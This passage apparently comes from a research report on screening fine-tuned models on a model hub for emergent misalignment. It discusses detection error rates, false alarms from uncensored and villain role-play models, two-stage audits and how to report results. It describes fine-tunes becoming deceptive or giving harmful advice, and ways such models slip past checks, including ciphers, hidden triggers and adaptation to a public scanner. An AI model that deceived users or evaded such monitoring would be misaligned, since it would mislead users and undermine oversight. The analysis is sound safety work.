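where r is how often the original model shows the behaviour and r′ how often the fine-tune does. If deception rises from 20% to 60%, for instance, the score is 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5. The average over all behaviours and datasets ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, so the same bad data can badly damage one model and leave another almost unchanged. Qwen3.8-27B may owe its result to its unusual architecture, in which the adapters reached the attention matrices of only 16 of the 64 layers. A full fine-tune of it might be less resistant.

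Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, while Domingues's team found no clear relationship between size and susceptibility. However, the largest model Domingues's team tested had 70 billion weights, so their benchmark did not cover the sizes at which Schreiber and Goldstein found consistent effects from insecure code.

EMERGE also shows that a check can miss a misaligned model because of how it defines misalignment. The insecure-code fine-tunes had an average misalignment rate of zero on the eight questions from the original study of emergent misalignment, but their discrimination score rose by 0.18. Fine-tunes on misaligned mathematics answers also had a rate of zero, but their deception score rose by 0.31. Among pairs of fine-tunes with identical rates on the eight questions, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one behaviour. The trait-space check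 predicts a single misalignment rate of this kind, so it could predict the rate correctly and still pass a model that had become deceptive.

Neither study measured what share of uploads are misaligned. The "two of twelve" result comes from deliberately training base models on insecure code, and few people upload such fine-tunes. Bad advice has stronger effects than bad code, so the share probably depends on how many publishers train on harmful advice without noticing. For twelve of the datasets, Domingues's team also trained matching adapters on good answers to the same prompts, and these showed almost no increase in misalignment. If ordinary fine-tuning data have similarly little effect, the share is more likely to be near 0.1% than 1%, but this is a guess.

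*Safety Direction Adapter* (Han and Takahashi, 2026) compared a few publicly uploaded derivatives of Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen3-1.7B with the official chat models. The Llama derivatives scored an average of 4.9 points lower on resisting harmful requests, but that average includes Meta's own raw model, which is not a community fine-tune. Without it, the average drop is 3.1 points. One of the remaining seven models scored 14.2 points worse than the official version, and another scored 6.2 points better. The Qwen derivatives showed no average drop. Han and Takahashi favoured well-documented models and deliberately included some unsafe ones, so their sample can't show how common such drops are on the Hub. They also tested willingness to help with harmful requests, which differs from emergent misalignment.

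### Uploads that differ from the test sets

A check's laboratory error rates apply only to models like those in the test, and the Hub hosts models far more unusual than harmless ones trained on number sequences.

Models with their refusals removed could cause the most trouble, because the check might mistake missing refusals for misalignment. According to 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), publishers put 3,471 original models of this kind on the Hub between January 2024 and early March 2026, and others made 8,164 compressed copies. New originals rose from about 89 to 338 a month after the release of Heretic. An earlier study, *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), found 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models, or about 1.7%. At that rate, a million language models would include some 16,600 uncensored ones. If the check flagged them all as misaligned,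 its false alarms could nearly double.

Fine-tuning a model to answer in another language, such as Kashmiri, will probably shift its activations just before the answer, even though nothing harmful has happened. A hub should include harmless language fine-tunes in its calibration to measure this shift.

Fine-tunes of other fine-tunes can cause both kinds of error. Comparing an upload with the original release should reveal misalignment inherited from its parent, but it also picks up the accumulated harmless changes from several rounds of training. The trait-space check already had trouble with long harmless training runs, so this comparison may cause more false alarms.

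### When a villain model gets a flag

Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Beware of Your Po!*, trained 95 versions of Llama 3 8B, each to play one character. The original model refused 98.5% of harmful requests, and the role-play versions refused 74.8% on average. Refusals fell most for the more villainous characters, but they fell for friendly ones too. The version that played Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*, used his playful tone to justify harmful answers.

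A publisher has some reason to accept this. In experiments for *The Rise of Darkness* (2025), safety scores fell steadily as the share of villain dialogue in the training data rose from zero to 50%, while the role-play improved. Zhao's team developed a training method that reduces this trade-off. Llama trained this way refused 87% of harmful requests across three test sets, compared with 73% after ordinary role-play training, and played its characters about equally well.

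If a scanner flags a model made to play villains, the publisher may object that the model is doing what it should. The objection is fair if the model is villainous only when playing a character, since someone who sets up a scene with a poisoner wants the poisoner to sound like one. But if the model recommends an overdose to a user who asks an ordinary question about sleeping pills without setting up a scene, the flag is correct, whatever the publisher intended.

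Some evidence suggests that role-play and misalignment also differ inside the model. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play historical people such as Darwin. They measured how far the model's activations for those people's mistaken beliefs moved toward its activations for true statements, on a scale where 0 is the average false statement and 1 the average true one. Role-play training moved the beliefs by 0.05. In a misaligned version of the same model, false statements about historical evils moved by 0.28. When challenged, the role-play models stood by their false claims 14% of the time, compared with 56% for the misaligned model.

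This suggests that a check could learn to tell a model playing a character from a misaligned one, but does not yet demonstrate it, because most of the characters were historical figures rather than villains. More thorough character training also made the models defend their false claims 62% of the time, so some role-play uploads may be harder to distinguish from misaligned models.

A behavioural evaluation can test this more directly by running the same questions with and without the character's system prompt. If the model gives harmful answers only with the prompt, the scan should report that and not label the model generally misaligned.

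### Sending flagged models to a second test

Nghiem's team proposes using the trait-space check to decide which models need a behavioural evaluation. JFrog's malware scanner already works in two steps. According to JFrog, it first finds models that run code when they load, and a second system then checks whether that code is malicious.

If 0.1% of the 310,000 uploads in the backlog were misaligned and error rates matched those in the laboratory, the first step would leave 6,498 models for the long evaluation, about 2% of the backlog. At $2.30 each, these evaluations would cost around $15,000. The 350,000 checks of new uploads and versions each year would add about 20 evaluations a day.

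The second test makes mistakes too. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, built an AI agent that could read a fine-tune's training data, question the model before and after training, and run tests on it. The agent detected 56.2% of harmful fine-tunes at a false positive rate of 1%. A standard set of harmful requests, without the agent's other tools, detected only 19.4%. Applying the agent's rates to the flagged models gives:

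| | Misaligned | Harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads in the backlog | 310 | 309,690 |
| Flagged by the cheap check | 304 | 6,194 |
| Confirmed by the second test | 171 | 62 |

Now 73% of the confirmed flags are right, but the hub misses 133 misaligned models that the first check had caught. With the standard test alone, it would confirm flags on 59 misaligned models and 62 harmless ones, so fewer than half would be right.

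These figures may be too pessimistic about accidental misalignment, because Egler and colleagues tested attacks designed to escape detection, including some that used ciphers or hidden triggers. But a hub usually has no access to the training data, which could make detection harder. The 1% false positive rate also comes from only 100 audits of five harmless models. The calculation assumes that the two tests make unrelated mistakes, but a villain model could easily evade both.

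The result also depends on the choice of questions. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the original insecure-code version of GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 20% of the eight selected questions but only 6% of the 48 questions that its creators had registered in advance. A hub that confirmed a flag only above 6% might clear the best-known example of emergent misalignment. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) found in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* that safety results varied surprisingly after trivial changes to the fine-tuning setup. A publisher who retrains a model with nearly the same settings may get a different verdict, so a result should apply only to the exact weights that the hub tested.

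The second test should include questions on deception and discrimination to catch more of the behaviours that EMERGE measures, and should report those results separately. A person can then read the answers from the roughly 230 models with confirmed flags, whereas reading those from all 6,498 would not be feasible.

The hub should also evaluate some of the models that pass the first check, to find out what the check misses. If the laboratory rates are correct, a random sample of 3,000 such models would most likely contain no misaligned ones. Finding three would suggest that the check misses far more than 1.8% of misaligned models, that far more than 0.1% of models are misaligned, or both. The miss rate could rise over time, since uploaders can adapt to a public scanner.

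### A badge or a report

The existing scanners' "suspicious" label is too broad because it covers harmless code as well as attacks. In March 2025, JFrog counted more than 28,000 models on the Hub marked as suspicious. Users saw the same label on a legitimate model with three million downloads a month and on one containing a command that opened the Windows calculator, a common way to demonstrate that a file can run any program.

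JFrog says that people respond by ignoring the label, which is plausible, though it gave no data on users' behaviour. Those 28,000 models were about 2% of the 1.41 million repositories that Protect AI had scanned by the following month. A misalignment check with a 2.0% false positive rate would flag roughly the same share. If the hub published every flag from its first misalignment check, users would probably learn to ignore that label too.

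If 0.1% of models are misaligned, a hub could put a "safe" badge on every model without checking any and still be right 99.9% of the time, so the badge's high accuracy would not show that the check works. Users may also take "safe" to mean that the model will refuse harmful requests or has no hidden trigger, but a misalignment check establishes neither.

A short report avoids much of this. It should name the base model, the exact version of the upload and the version of the check, and give the score and the threshold for a flag. It should also give the known error rates for that kind of upload, since these differ so much between adapters and full fine-tunes. The table compares a badge with possible wording for a report; the figures for individual models are invented.

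| What happened | Badge | Report |
|---|---|---|
| The first check found nothing | Safe | "Predicted misalignment rate 1.2%, below the 6% threshold. In tests on full fine-tunes, this check missed 22% of misaligned models. It does not test for hidden triggers." |
| The first check raised a flag | Unsafe | "Predicted misalignment rate 7.4%, above the 6% threshold. Further testing is under way. Most models flagged at this stage are expected to be harmless." |
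| The second test confirmed the flag | Unsafe | "Without a role-play prompt, 62 of 560 answers (11%) were misaligned. Read the answers." |
| The second test cleared the model | Safe | "The first check raised a flag, but only 3 of 560 answers (0.5%) were misaligned." |
| The hub has no calibration for the base model | None | "Not assessed, because this check has not been calibrated for the base model." |

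The second message should go only to the publisher until the evaluation is finished. The last message avoids the ambiguity that a missing badge creates in the Hub's virus scan.

Parts of this design already exist. *Hugging Face Unsafe Models*, by the security company Mend, describes a system that separates "Suspected Unsafe" from "Confirmed Unsafe" and "Known False Positive". VirusTotal links its verdict on the Hub to a full public report, and JFrog publishes its reasons even when it dismisses a warning. The file list could therefore keep a one-line result that links to the details. How the Hub responds to a confirmed model, for example by adding a warning or removing it, is a separate decision.

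The report could also estimate the chance that a flag is right, but that chance depends on how common misalignment is among similar uploads. At the laboratory error rates, a flag is right 4.7% of the time for a model from a group in which 0.1% are misaligned, and 92% of the time for a model whose listed training dataset has made 20% of earlier fine-tunes misaligned. Until the hub has measured how common misalignment is in such groups of real uploads, it should publish the check's error rates and leave this estimate out.
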